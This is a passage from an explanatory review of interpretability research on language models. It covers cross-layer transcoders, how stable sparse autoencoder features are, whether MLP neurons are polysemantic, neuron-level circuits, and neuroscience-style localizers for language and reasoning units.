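tanh(c × length of all the feature's output vectors joined together × activity)

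where c is a constant. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers has a joined length of √9, or 3. Because tanh flattens out, its penalty is at most three times that of a feature that writes to one layer. Nine separate features would incur nine times the penalty. Training therefore favours a single early feature, whether it stands for nine copies of the same thing or bypasses a real calculation. The crosscoder's penalty adds up the lengths layer by layer, so it lacks this particular bias.

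The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary. In these models, per-layer and cross-layer transcoders sometimes imply very different circuits for the same behaviour. When they do, at least one of the two must be misleading, but the disagreement alone doesn't show which.

Ameisen and colleagues treat each graph as a hypothesis and test it by intervening on the original model. Their graph for 36 + 59 in Haiku has one route that works out the last digit and others that estimate the size of the sum. When they suppressed the features for the final 6, the answer changed from 95 to 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became the one that 9 + 9 would give. Suppressing the features for the final 9 gave 91, although the same reasoning predicts 92 (6 + 6 = 12). The graph correctly showed that the routes are separate, but it did not capture exactly how they work.

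In a broader test on 20 prompts, the team ablated every feature in the graphs and measured the effect on later features. The rank correlation with the graphs' predictions was 0.72. This is weaker evidence for the graphs than it seems, because with attention held fixed, the method nearly guarantees that a feature will have the predicted direct effect on another. The researchers explain that only the indirect effects really test the graph.

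They also disturbed the original model and its replacement in the same way and compared how the disturbance spread. One layer later, the changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The match became much worse over several more layers. Separate transcoders showed a broadly similar decline, with errors that were smaller at first but accumulated slightly faster.

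On this measure, jumping over layers does not make a replacement much less faithful overall. But an average over many disturbances could easily miss a skipped step in one circuit. A more direct test would stop a later layer from reading what an earlier one had added. A feature built across the two layers should largely survive if they build it in parallel, but not if the later layer depends on the earlier one's result.

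Cross-layer transcoders remove the boundary between successive MLP blocks, but they also leave the attention heads in place, so the boundary between MLP blocks and attention remains. For the "Aunt Sally" text, the graph from Haiku shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the prediction "Sally", but not that the model attended to that earlier token because it followed "Aunt".

### Different dictionaries from the same network

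Learned features don't have fixed borders chosen by engineers, as layers do, but their number and meaning depend on how researchers train the dictionary. A broad feature in a small dictionary often becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary, which is called feature splitting. For example, researchers found that a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters.

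Splitting affects cross-layer features too. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Features also seemed to become less general as the transcoder grew. The team often deals with this by grouping related features by hand. In one circuit, they treat three features for the word "digital" in different contexts as a single unit, because all that matters there is that the word starts with D. This is reasonable, but it makes the unit in the finished diagram partly the researchers' choice.

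In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) asked whether a large enough sparse autoencoder would learn the network's true features. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units cannot be divided further. To test completeness, they trained eight sparse autoencoders, with 768 to 98,304 features each, on one layer of GPT-2 small, then moved features from the larger autoencoders into the smaller ones.

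Some of the moved features improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing information. Others made it worse because they duplicated information already in the dictionary, and the researchers had to remove the old features before adding the new ones. The missing features don't fundamentally challenge the idea of true features, since a larger dictionary might find more of them.

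More seriously, large dictionaries can also merge features. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary might have six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A larger one could have nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active. The sparsity penalty favours the larger dictionary, even if the network represents colour and shape separately.

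Leask and colleagues found signs of such merging by training a second sparse autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. The second autoencoder split an "Einstein" feature into pieces that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", and the pieces resembled features from smaller dictionaries. This shows that the Einstein feature can be divided, but not that the network builds it from those pieces. The direction for Einstein could overlap with the one for scientists simply because the two often occur in similar texts.

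Even dictionaries of the same size can contain different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. An algorithm paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in the other to maximize the average similarity. A feature counted as shared if its reading and writing directions both gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for each.

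In Pythia 160M, two dictionaries of about 33,000 features each had only 42% of their features in common. In Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per dictionary, the figure was 30%. A feature for adverbs such as "often" and "sometimes" appeared in both Pythia dictionaries, while one for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations had no real counterpart in the other dictionary. Many of the unshared features were hard to interpret, but some, like the country-name feature, had a clear meaning.

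Paulo and Belrose trained nine dictionaries for Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the others. Each dictionary could be capturing a different part of one long list of true features, in which case training more dictionaries should gradually produce a match for every feature. The unmatched share fell slowly as dictionaries were added, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. This makes that explanation less convincing, although nine dictionaries are too few to rule it out.

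The amount of disagreement depends on the method. Longer training increased the overlap, and larger dictionaries reduced it. The older ReLU design gave more consistent features than the newer TopK design, which keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 that used the older design and smaller dictionaries had found more than 90% of features in common. Greater consistency is welcome, but a method can produce the same wrong features each time.

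These experiments used sparse autoencoders at single sites, so the percentages may not apply to cross-layer transcoders. The "during" test shows that cross-layer features split, but it doesn't show how much they would change if training were repeated from a new random start.

### The same fault as in brain maps?

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, write that such features are "underdetermined" as mechanisms, meaning that the evidence does not single out one set of them. They rely on Leask and colleagues for this and ran no new experiment. Their paper compares interpretability with neuroscience at length but does not compare it with cortical mapping.

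Choosing the size of a feature dictionary raises the same problem as drawing brain maps like Brodmann's. Anatomists divide the same kind of tissue into very different numbers of areas and disagree about when to stop. With a feature dictionary, however, the researcher sets the number in advance.

The disagreement between dictionaries is in one respect worse than the disagreement between anatomists. Anatomists studied different brains and judged the borders by eye, so individual variation and human error explain some of their disagreement. Paulo and Belrose used one network, one set of data and one automatic procedure, and most of the features still differed between dictionaries.

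Dictionaries agree on some features, just as nearly every method finds the edge of V1. The features that all nine of Paulo and Belrose's dictionaries shared tended to be active most often and were easier to interpret on average. They are probably the best candidates for something real in the network. But frequently active features also provide more training examples, so the dictionaries may agree on them partly because they are easy to learn.

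Hu and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which individual features were unstable but the subspaces they occupied, meaning the sets of directions they jointly covered, were reproducible. Similarly, two maps of the cortex could agree on the extent of a territory but divide it differently. A subspace might therefore be a safer unit than a feature, though a less specific one.

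A parcellation must put each piece of cortex in one region, but features can overlap. A dictionary could contain both "scientist" and "Einstein", and both could be active on the same text. In practice, training discourages this because activating the second feature increases the sparsity penalty. Ameisen and colleagues think the field probably needs dictionaries with several levels, so that general and specific features can coexist.

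Learned features therefore avoid only part of the problem with brain maps. They can follow a function across layers, as Hayden wants neuroscientists to follow functions across brain areas. But different methods of learning features still produce different features, and sometimes two runs of the same method do too.

### Useful without being unique

Leask and colleagues think sparse autoencoders may still be useful and suggest trying several sizes to see which suits the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise recommend treating a dictionary as a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of the network's activity. A broad feature for chemistry may be best for sorting texts by subject, while someone studying how a model recalls the properties of sodium will need a narrower one.

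In the arithmetic experiment, for example, another dictionary might divide the features for the digit 6 differently, but suppressing them would still have changed 95 to 98. The prediction is about what the model does, so an experiment can confirm it even if other sets of features are possible.

This reply works less well when someone needs a complete list of features. Some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and so verify, for instance, that it will never lie. If training a dictionary from a new random start changes most of its features, then not finding a deception feature in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model has none.

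## Neurons in MLP blocks, abandoned as units and then reconsidered

Early interpretability research concentrated on neurons because engineers decide how many each MLP block has, everyone who examines a network finds the same ones, and finding them doesn't require training a second network. Two feature dictionaries trained on the same network, by contrast, can contain different features. By 2023 much of the field had stopped treating neurons as units of analysis, but in 2026 several groups of researchers argued that this was premature.

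Neurons fell out of favour because many of them respond to unrelated things. For example, one neuron in Inception v1, an image-recognition network, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) concluded from such cases that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Superposition was a possible explanation, and it suggested training a sparse autoencoder to find the features instead of studying neurons one by one.

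### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

Polysemanticity is a behaviour of neurons, and superposition is only one possible reason for it. The Alignment Forum post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* gives three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. In the simplest, the features are at right angles but do not line up with the neurons.

Suppose a network has two neurons and two features. Feature A gives the neurons activities of 0.71 and 0.71, and feature B gives them 0.71 and −0.71. Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the dot product of the two directions is zero, so a researcher who knows the directions can read each feature exactly, even when both are present. Neurons might also appear polysemantic because features are not directions at all, or because the network represents inputs compositionally, without separate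 features.

Superposition among neurons always makes some of them polysemantic, because if a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature.

In the example with two features, a researcher only has to rotate the axes and doesn't need a dictionary with more entries than there are neurons. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to show that a network needs such a dictionary.

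Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) does expect something like it in the residual stream, where the need for compression is much greater. Superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and the work of correcting the errors would probably outweigh the benefit. Linsefors also notes that the parameter decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues found fewer active subcomponents in the MLP blocks than there are neurons. If each neuron took part in many separate computations, one might expect more subcomponents than neurons. This last argument is fairly weak, because the decomposition failed to capture much of what its small model had learned late in training.

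### Circuits made of neurons

Earlier comparisons suggested that sparse autoencoders give simpler circuits than neurons do. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that most of the difference came from how researchers had made those comparisons.

Researchers can measure an MLP block at its activations or its outputs. The *activations* are the activities of its neurons, one number each. The *outputs* are what the second matrix computes from those activities, one number for each dimension of the residual stream. Earlier work had used the outputs to represent the network's own units, but each output is a weighted sum over every neuron in the block. The block applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately, but not to the outputs, which is some reason to expect the network to use neurons as units. When Arora and colleagues measured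 activations instead of outputs, the circuits became about 100 times smaller.

They tested this on subject-verb agreement, mainly with Llama 3.1 8B. Each example is a pair of unfinished sentences, such as "The parents", which needs "are", and "The parent", which needs "is". Harder examples put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, they used 300 pairs to find a circuit and 40 others to test it. They measured performance by the margin, m, between the model's scores for the right and wrong verb forms.

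The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, too many to ablate one by one, so the researchers estimated each neuron's importance from gradients. A gradient is the rate at which m changes as the neuron's activity changes. In a nonlinear network, this rate varies with the activity, so the usual method, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at several steps between the neuron's activity on one sentence and its activity on the other. This method is slow and can be noisy in deep networks.

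Arora and colleagues replaced it with a method called RelP. For a given sentence, RelP freezes the attention patterns, the rescaling factors and the nonlinear part of each neuron at their current values. Where the network multiplies two quantities, RelP halves the gradient through each so that it does not count their joint effect twice. The score for a neuron is then

score = (activity on original sentence − activity on altered sentence) × gradient of m in the simplified network

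This needs one backward pass through the network, whereas the researchers used ten for integrated gradients. They used the simplified network only to choose neurons and ran all the tests on the original.

To test a circuit, they set every neuron outside it to its average activity, much as Wang and colleagues had done with heads, and calculated

faithfulness = (m for the circuit alone − m with everything ablated) / (m for the full model − m with everything ablated)

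A perfect circuit should score 1 when everything outside it is ablated, and 0 when the circuit is ablated and everything else is kept. With RelP, about 200 neurons came close to perfect on both tests.

That was about as good as circuits built from the features of published sparse autoencoders. With integrated gradients, the neuron circuits had still been somewhat larger than the autoencoder circuits, so both changes were necessary to close the gap. The researchers report further support from two Gemma 2 models. Neurons also did well when the method used single sentences instead of matched pairs, which matters because most text does not come in such pairs.

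Arora and colleagues make a similar complaint about Ameisen and colleagues, who compared their cross-layer transcoders with neurons selected by how active they were. A very active neuron may have little effect on the answer, so selecting the neurons by attribution would have been fairer.

These results are good evidence that researchers can find a small circuit for agreement without a learned dictionary, but they are not evidence that each of the 200 neurons has only one function. A neuron could be essential for choosing between "is" and "are" and also do something unrelated in computer code. As with heads, polysemantic neurons can still be good units for predicting what an ablation will do.

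In a second experiment, the researchers studied what individual neurons do by asking Llama 3.1 8B Instruct 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, the model has to connect Dallas to Texas and then Texas to Austin. On the Dallas question, RelP identified 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. Anthropic researchers had used a cross-layer transcoder to find the same kinds of groups in a different model.

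Arora and colleagues then multiplied the activity of each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the group's label. When they suppressed the Texas group, for instance, the model still answered with a state capital, but of a different state. Changing the strength of a single neuron in layer 23 had a consistent effect across all the questions, and in most of them it could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

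The layer 23 result is impressive because it involves one neuron and many questions. The six groups are weaker evidence, since the researchers selected 23 of the 257 neurons for their clear descriptions and chose a separate factor for each group. The experiment shows that some important neurons are readable, but provides little evidence about the other 234. The researchers acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. In the agreement task, they needed about 100,000 connections between neurons to reach a faithfulness of just over 80%.

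### Do most neurons have one job?

Many recent models, including Llama and Qwen, use *gated* neurons, which read the residual stream in two ways and multiply the results:

activity = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here x is the residual stream at one token position, and g and u are two sets of reading weights. SiLU is close to zero for strongly negative inputs and rises steadily for positive ones, so the first factor acts as a gate. The second factor mostly determines whether the activity is positive or negative. The neuron then adds its activity times a fixed vector, w, to the stream. Negative activity therefore subtracts a multiple of w, so a neuron can have a different use for each sign.

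*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) proposed treating the two signs, or poles, separately. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped find some of the evidence that first persuaded the field that networks use superposition. In preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, often with smaller related ones. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% were not yet understood.

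Earlier studies found neurons much less interpretable. In 2023, Anthropic researchers rated neurons in a small one-layer model on a scale from 0 to 14, and the median neuron scored 0. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models.

Part of the difference comes from how a job is defined. Counting a neuron's positive and negative poles separately makes a network look cleaner, because a neuron with an unrelated job for each sign counts as two clean poles. If 90% of poles were clean and a neuron's two poles were independent, only about 81% of neurons would have two clean poles, and many of those might still have two jobs.

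The definition of a related offshoot matters even more. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this recursive generalization and considers it much less worrying than an arbitrary mixture. The history explains why these inputs share a neuron, but someone who sees the neuron fire still has to work out whether the text contains "iy" or "do it yourself".

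The percentage also depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata says readers should not take the exact figure too seriously, and calls the whole essay a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's evidence from image recognition is a stronger challenge to the old explanation, superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. After changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with the same model size and training data, 99% to 100% were. If the original neurons had been confusing because the network had run out of room, a network of the same size should have had the same problem. Neurons in smaller versions didn't mix unrelated things either, but covered broader categories, such as cars in general instead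 of particular kinds of car. This is a good reason to doubt that superposition explained the original network, though it doesn't settle what happens in language models.

In a more technical study in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many small MLP blocks. They traced which earlier neurons make a given neuron fire and which later neurons use its output, then grouped similar cases into "modes". This is better than judging only whether the texts look alike, because the network may use a neuron in the same way on two texts that seem unrelated. Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest, but some were truly polysemantic.

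Tigges and colleagues also tested written descriptions of the neurons. Given a description, a judge model predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire in a passage. This test was probably easy, because the alternative was random text, which seldom mentions a neuron's subject, such as Colorado. A harder test used the descriptions to simulate strong activations token by token. Replacing an ablated neuron with its simulated activity repaired 73% of the damage that such a method could have repaired. The researchers could also write texts that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

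In each case, the descriptions worked best for strong activations, which also had the largest effect on the model. The claim that a neuron has one function therefore applies mostly to the highest and lowest few percent of its activations. testingthewaters (2026) notes in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether the results apply to models with unpublished architectures, but expects that at least some do.

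### What a neuron adds to the output

Most of the older evidence against treating neurons as units came from studying which inputs make them fire. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what each neuron contributes to the output, and tested their interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once.

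One of their examples is a neuron in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It fires on a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron looks polysemantic if judged by its inputs, but its output makes "John" more likely in both cases. An automatic description based on when the neuron fires did not mention John.

The 1% figure is not comparable with Cammarata's 90%, because Shone and Dunlap counted the concepts that a neuron contributes *at once*. A neuron that helps with one concept in one text and an unrelated concept in another could pass their test, though it would be polysemantic in the usual sense. Their result still matters for anyone tracing a circuit on a particular text, because a neuron's contribution there will seldom be ambiguous.

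They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. This is somewhat surprising, since Lindsey and colleagues found that the directions of most learned features drift from layer to layer. Both results could be true if later layers can still read a feature's old direction after the network has started to represent it in a slightly different one.

### Splitting neurons into smaller parts

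Other researchers in 2026 still considered the neuron too large a unit. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) describes polysemantic neurons as widespread and uses several cooperating AI agents to explain them. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) instead splits a neuron's weights with a method called ROTATE, which does not require running the model on any text.

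ROTATE starts with one of a neuron's weight vectors, w, and compares it with every token in the model's vocabulary. A vector that stands for a single concept should match a few tokens very strongly and most tokens hardly at all. Kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy the extremes of a distribution are, is high in such cases. ROTATE therefore searches for a rotated vector, v, that minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's token scores) + 1 − cos(v, w)

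The first term favours vectors with a few strong matches, and the second keeps v close to the original. The number λ sets the balance between them. ROTATE then hides the tokens that v matched best and searches again, 50 times for each weight vector. The researchers call the resulting vectors vocabulary channels.

They tested 100 random neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Gemma 2 2B. In one test, a language model wrote texts to fit a channel's description, and the researchers checked whether these texts made the neuron fire more strongly than other texts did. They did so for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the layer, compared with 33% to 49% for matching features from sparse autoencoders. In another test, a judge chose which of five descriptions explained a neuron's response to a text. It was right 49% to 60% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

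Removing a channel from a neuron's reading weights largely stopped the neuron from firing on texts that matched that channel and left its other responses almost unchanged. Some of this follows from the method, because the researchers assigned each text to the channel it matched best, so removing that channel will tend to affect those texts most. They also removed channels from the output vector and had the model describe the remaining vector in words. Words belonging to the removed channel appeared 87% to 90% less often, while removing a different channel made them slightly more common.

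Avrahamy and colleagues write that when a neuron fires, it promotes all of its output channels together. This seems to contradict Shone and Dunlap, who rarely found two unrelated concepts at once. But ROTATE runs 50 searches whether the neuron has one function or twenty, so the number of channels doesn't show how many functions the neuron has. Several channels might cover related words, and others might be too weak to matter in real text. ROTATE is also biased towards concepts that correspond to particular tokens, so it may miss a function that has no obvious vocabulary.

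The two lines of work agree more closely on activation strength. On the texts that activated neurons most, descriptions built from channels did about as well as those from a simpler method that used the neuron's strongest examples and the words its weights match. The channel descriptions were more clearly better on moderately strong activations. So a neuron may have one main use when it fires strongly and more varied uses when it fires less strongly, and researchers will reach different conclusions depending on which range they study.

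### One job, many neurons

Even if every neuron had exactly one function, most functions might still require many neurons. There is now fairly good evidence that each neuron has one function, at least when it activates strongly, but the evidence is mostly against each function belonging to a single neuron.

Shone and Dunlap found that researchers usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was readable even though it was spread across many neurons. This fits the experiments on layers, where a typical fact also needed several steps.

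In a companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text and to steer models. The neurons steered about as well as trained methods but were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This may be because steering needs only a suitable output vector, whereas a good detector has to catch every kind of harmful text, and there may be no small set of neurons that covers them all.

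In the Goodfire work, Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8% of neurons in the expert blocks that each token passed through, which raised their model's prediction error by just 2.9%. A reply, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), measured how many neurons 23 open models need for each token under the same 2.9% limit on added error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. The number also rose in the three other families of models without expert blocks, by a factor of 1.4 to 6.1.

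These figures are consistent with each neuron having a single function, because predicting one token may involve thousands of separate functions. But they also show that understanding individual neurons falls far short of understanding the model, since an analyst who understood all 286,000 neurons would still have to explain how they combine.

The connections between neurons are another difficulty. In Llama 3.1 8B, the 14,336 neurons of a single MLP block share a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, so the weights will link many pairs of neurons for no purpose. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, study such useless or harmful links between learned features and point out that even perfect features would have them. The same should apply to perfect neurons. Arora and colleagues partly avoid the problem by tracing connections on particular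 sentences, where a link from an inactive neuron carries no signal, but anyone who wants to interpret the whole network from its weights has to deal with these links.

### Mixed selectivity in the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have faced a similar question about single cells. Many neurons in the prefrontal cortex respond to combinations of variables, such as which object a monkey has just seen and which rule it must now follow. Neuroscientists call this mixed selectivity. As with polysemantic neurons, no single variable explains when such a neuron fires, but the mixture can itself be useful.

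Let a be 1 if the monkey saw a certain object and 0 otherwise, and let b be 1 if a certain rule applies and 0 otherwise. Suppose the monkey should respond when exactly one of the two is true. No weighted sum of a and b gives the right answer in all four cases, because a sum that rises with a alone and with b alone must rise further when both are 1. If another neuron responds only when both are true, its activity is ab, and a later neuron can calculate

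response = a + b − 2ab

The neuron that responds to ab detects one thing, the combination of object and rule, though it looks mixed to a researcher who studies objects and rules separately. A neuron whose activity is a + b is more like the one for cats and cars, because an activity of 1 could mean either the object or the rule.

Gated neurons in language models are well suited to detecting combinations because they multiply two values computed from the residual stream. Some neurons that seem polysemantic may therefore be detecting a combination that nobody has thought to look for. This is one reason to examine how the network uses a neuron, as Tigges and colleagues did, rather than simply list the topics that activate it.

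The comparison has limits. Mixed selectivity usually refers to variables within a task that the experimenter designed, whereas the cat-and-car neuron responds to things that have no task in common. A monkey can also perform only a few tasks while researchers record from a neuron, so a neuron that seems to have one function may have others that the experiment didn't test. Researchers can run a language model on billions of tokens and look for exceptions, so they are much better able to establish that a neuron has one function, although they still have to decide what counts as a single function.

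## Language-selective units found with a neuroscientist's test

A functional localizer starts from something the brain does and searches for the places involved, without using a map of areas. This is only half of the function-first approach Hayden recommends, because Hayden would rather ask how the brain does something than where. But it suits anyone who doubts that layers and heads are the right units, because it can select pieces from anywhere in a network.

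### Sentences and made-up words

To find the regions involved in language, neuroscientists scan people's brains while they read sentences and then lists of pronounceable non-words. Both tasks involve looking at letters, so comparing them should cancel out visual activity. The regions that respond more to the sentences make up the language network, which lies mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Researchers run the test on each person separately because averaging across a group blurs small patches and hides them. The regions need not be continuous or match any area on Brodmann's map.

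The evidence that these regions belong together goes beyond a single comparison, which would be weak on its own. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) write in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that the network responds whether people read or listen, looks similar across languages, and does not overlap with the regions for movement or for reasoning about other minds. People with damage only to this network have serious trouble with language but can still do arithmetic. Some critics of this research think it relies too heavily on fMRI.

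### The localizer in a language model

In November 2024, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran the test on 18 language models with up to 13 billion parameters. They used 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, all taken from neuroscience. They recorded the residual stream after every transformer layer and treated each of its coordinates as a unit. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers and a stream of 4,096 dimensions, which makes 131,072 units. The score for each unit was

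t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(s₁²/240 + s₂²/240)

The means are of the absolute value of the unit's activity, and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations for sentences and non-words. The 1% of units with the highest scores, about 1,300 in Llama 3 8B, made up the model's "language network".

The researchers then ablated units in ten of the models. The average score across these models and three collections of language tests fell from 73 to 45 without the language-selective 1% of units, but only to 71 without a random 1%. Removing just 0.125% of the units lowered the average to 61, but the effect varied by model, with Gemma-2B falling from 70 to 45 and Llama 3.1 8B losing less than two points. Given "The quick brown fox", every intact model continued with "jumps over the lazy dog", but Mistral 7B produced "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" without its language-selective units.

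The language-selective units clustered in some layers. This is weak evidence that those layers specialise in language, because a strong signal in the residual stream usually persists from one layer to the next, and the method counts it as a new unit in each layer.

Like the human language network, the units responded more to new sentences than to scrambled words or non-words, and more to ordinary language than to equations or computer code. Small sets of them also predicted people's brain activity better than random sets did, but sets of 0.5% or 1% of the units showed no reliable difference. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) reports that removing a core language set from six models weakened their match to brain activity in native speakers of English, Chinese and French. Removing a set that matters for language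 should have this effect, but so should any damage that garbles the model's activity.

### Damage to language, or just damage

The models lost much more than patients do. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that a model without its language-selective units cannot understand a question, so it fails every task given in words. Unlike the evidence from patients, the experiment therefore cannot show that language is separate from other abilities.

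Hanna and colleagues suggest that the units may not form a language network. In many models, a few outlier coordinates have activity up to 20 times larger than others in the same layer, and just storing their values imprecisely can ruin the model's performance. Setting them to zero also gives later layers an input unlike any they received in training. If the localizer selected outliers, ablation would cause a collapse that looked like the loss of language. Random sets of units are a poor control because they would rarely include many outliers.

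Their further claim, that the localizer tends to select outliers because their activity is so large, is less convincing. The score, t, divides by the variation in a unit's activity, so multiplying all of the unit's values by 20 would leave it unchanged. The test could instead select outliers because they help to predict frequent words, which are probably more likely to follow a piece of a real sentence than a string of non-words. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, found that outlier coordinates in the last layer of many models help to predict such words.

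One of the random controls suggests a similar problem. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5% of units lowered the average score by less than a point, but removing a random 1% lowered it by more than nine. This could happen if removing any of a few particular units greatly lowers the score and some random sets include them, although the published averages cannot confirm it. A fairer test would compare the language-selective units with other units whose activity is equally large, and replace the removed units' values with realistic ones instead of zeros.

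Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network by comparing circuits instead. In five models, they found circuits for five tasks about the form of language, such as subject-verb agreement, and five about its use, such as naming a country's capital or completing the sentence about Mary and John. The circuits were made of connections between heads and MLP blocks, and each recovered at least 85% of the model's performance. The team measured the overlap between two circuits by dividing the number of connections found in both by the number found in either. The median overlap was 0.15 between two form tasks and 0.11 between a form task and a use task, so there was little sign of a single network for form. However, circuits for form tasks worked better on other form tasks than on use tasks, which suggests that they share some mechanisms.

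### No consistent set for reasoning or other minds

AlKhamissi and colleagues also tried two other localizers from neuroscience. One contrasts hard arithmetic with easy arithmetic to find the brain's multiple demand network, which is active during many kinds of difficult task. The other contrasts stories about a person's false belief with stories about an outdated photograph to find regions involved in theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe.

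Only three of ten models showed the expected pattern for the multiple demand network, and four did for theory of mind. The other models may still have specialised units. Falcon 7B, for instance, scored 25% on a four-choice mathematics test before any ablation, which is no better than guessing, so there was no measurable ability for ablation to reduce.

The problem persisted in larger models. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with up to 90 billion parameters. They removed the 1% of units the localizer ranked highest, the 1% it ranked lowest, or a random 1%. Removing the highest-ranked units hurt performance no more than removing either of the other sets. On one mathematics test, removing the lowest-ranked units did significantly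 more damage than removing the highest-ranked ones.

The arithmetic units also mattered more for theory-of-mind tests than the theory-of-mind units did. A unit can therefore respond strongly to a contrast without contributing much to the corresponding task. The stimuli may partly explain this result, since the theory-of-mind localizer has only ten stories of each kind and the arithmetic one covers only addition and subtraction.

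### Four groups of neurons

Han, Andreas and colleagues got much clearer results in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (August 2026) by selecting neurons for their effect on the model's answer. They tested six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters on 46 tasks. The tasks covered four domains that neuroscientists associate with different brain networks: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), physical reasoning (such as whether an object floats) and social reasoning (such as how someone feels).

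Each task consisted of pairs of problems that differ slightly and have different answers, such as "86 + 15" and "86 + 16". The researchers scored every MLP neuron by multiplying its change in activity by a gradient, much as Arora and colleagues had done for subject-verb agreement. For each task, they kept the top 0.1% of neurons, which was between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model.

They measured the overlap between two tasks as the number of neurons selected for both, divided by the number selected for either. It averaged 12.9% within a domain and 3.0% across domains. For sets of equal size, this means that two tasks shared about 23% of their neurons within a domain and about 6% across domains. An algorithm that grouped the tasks by overlap, without knowing their domains, largely recovered the four domains, with an agreement score of 0.78 (1 is perfect and 0 is chance).

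So tasks in the same domain do tend to use the same neurons, but the modules are not fixed sets that every task in a domain uses. The modules are also not fully separate. Two random sets of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, and tasks from different domains shared about 60 times more neurons than that.

Han and colleagues then disabled the neurons selected for one task and tested the model on a different one. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percentage points when the second task was in the same domain and 2.5 points when it was not.

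| Domain of the disabled neurons | Number of tasks | Drop within the domain (points) | Drop in other domains (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 8 | 20.4 | 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning | 20 | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 9 | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 9 | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The difference for social reasoning was not statistically significant.

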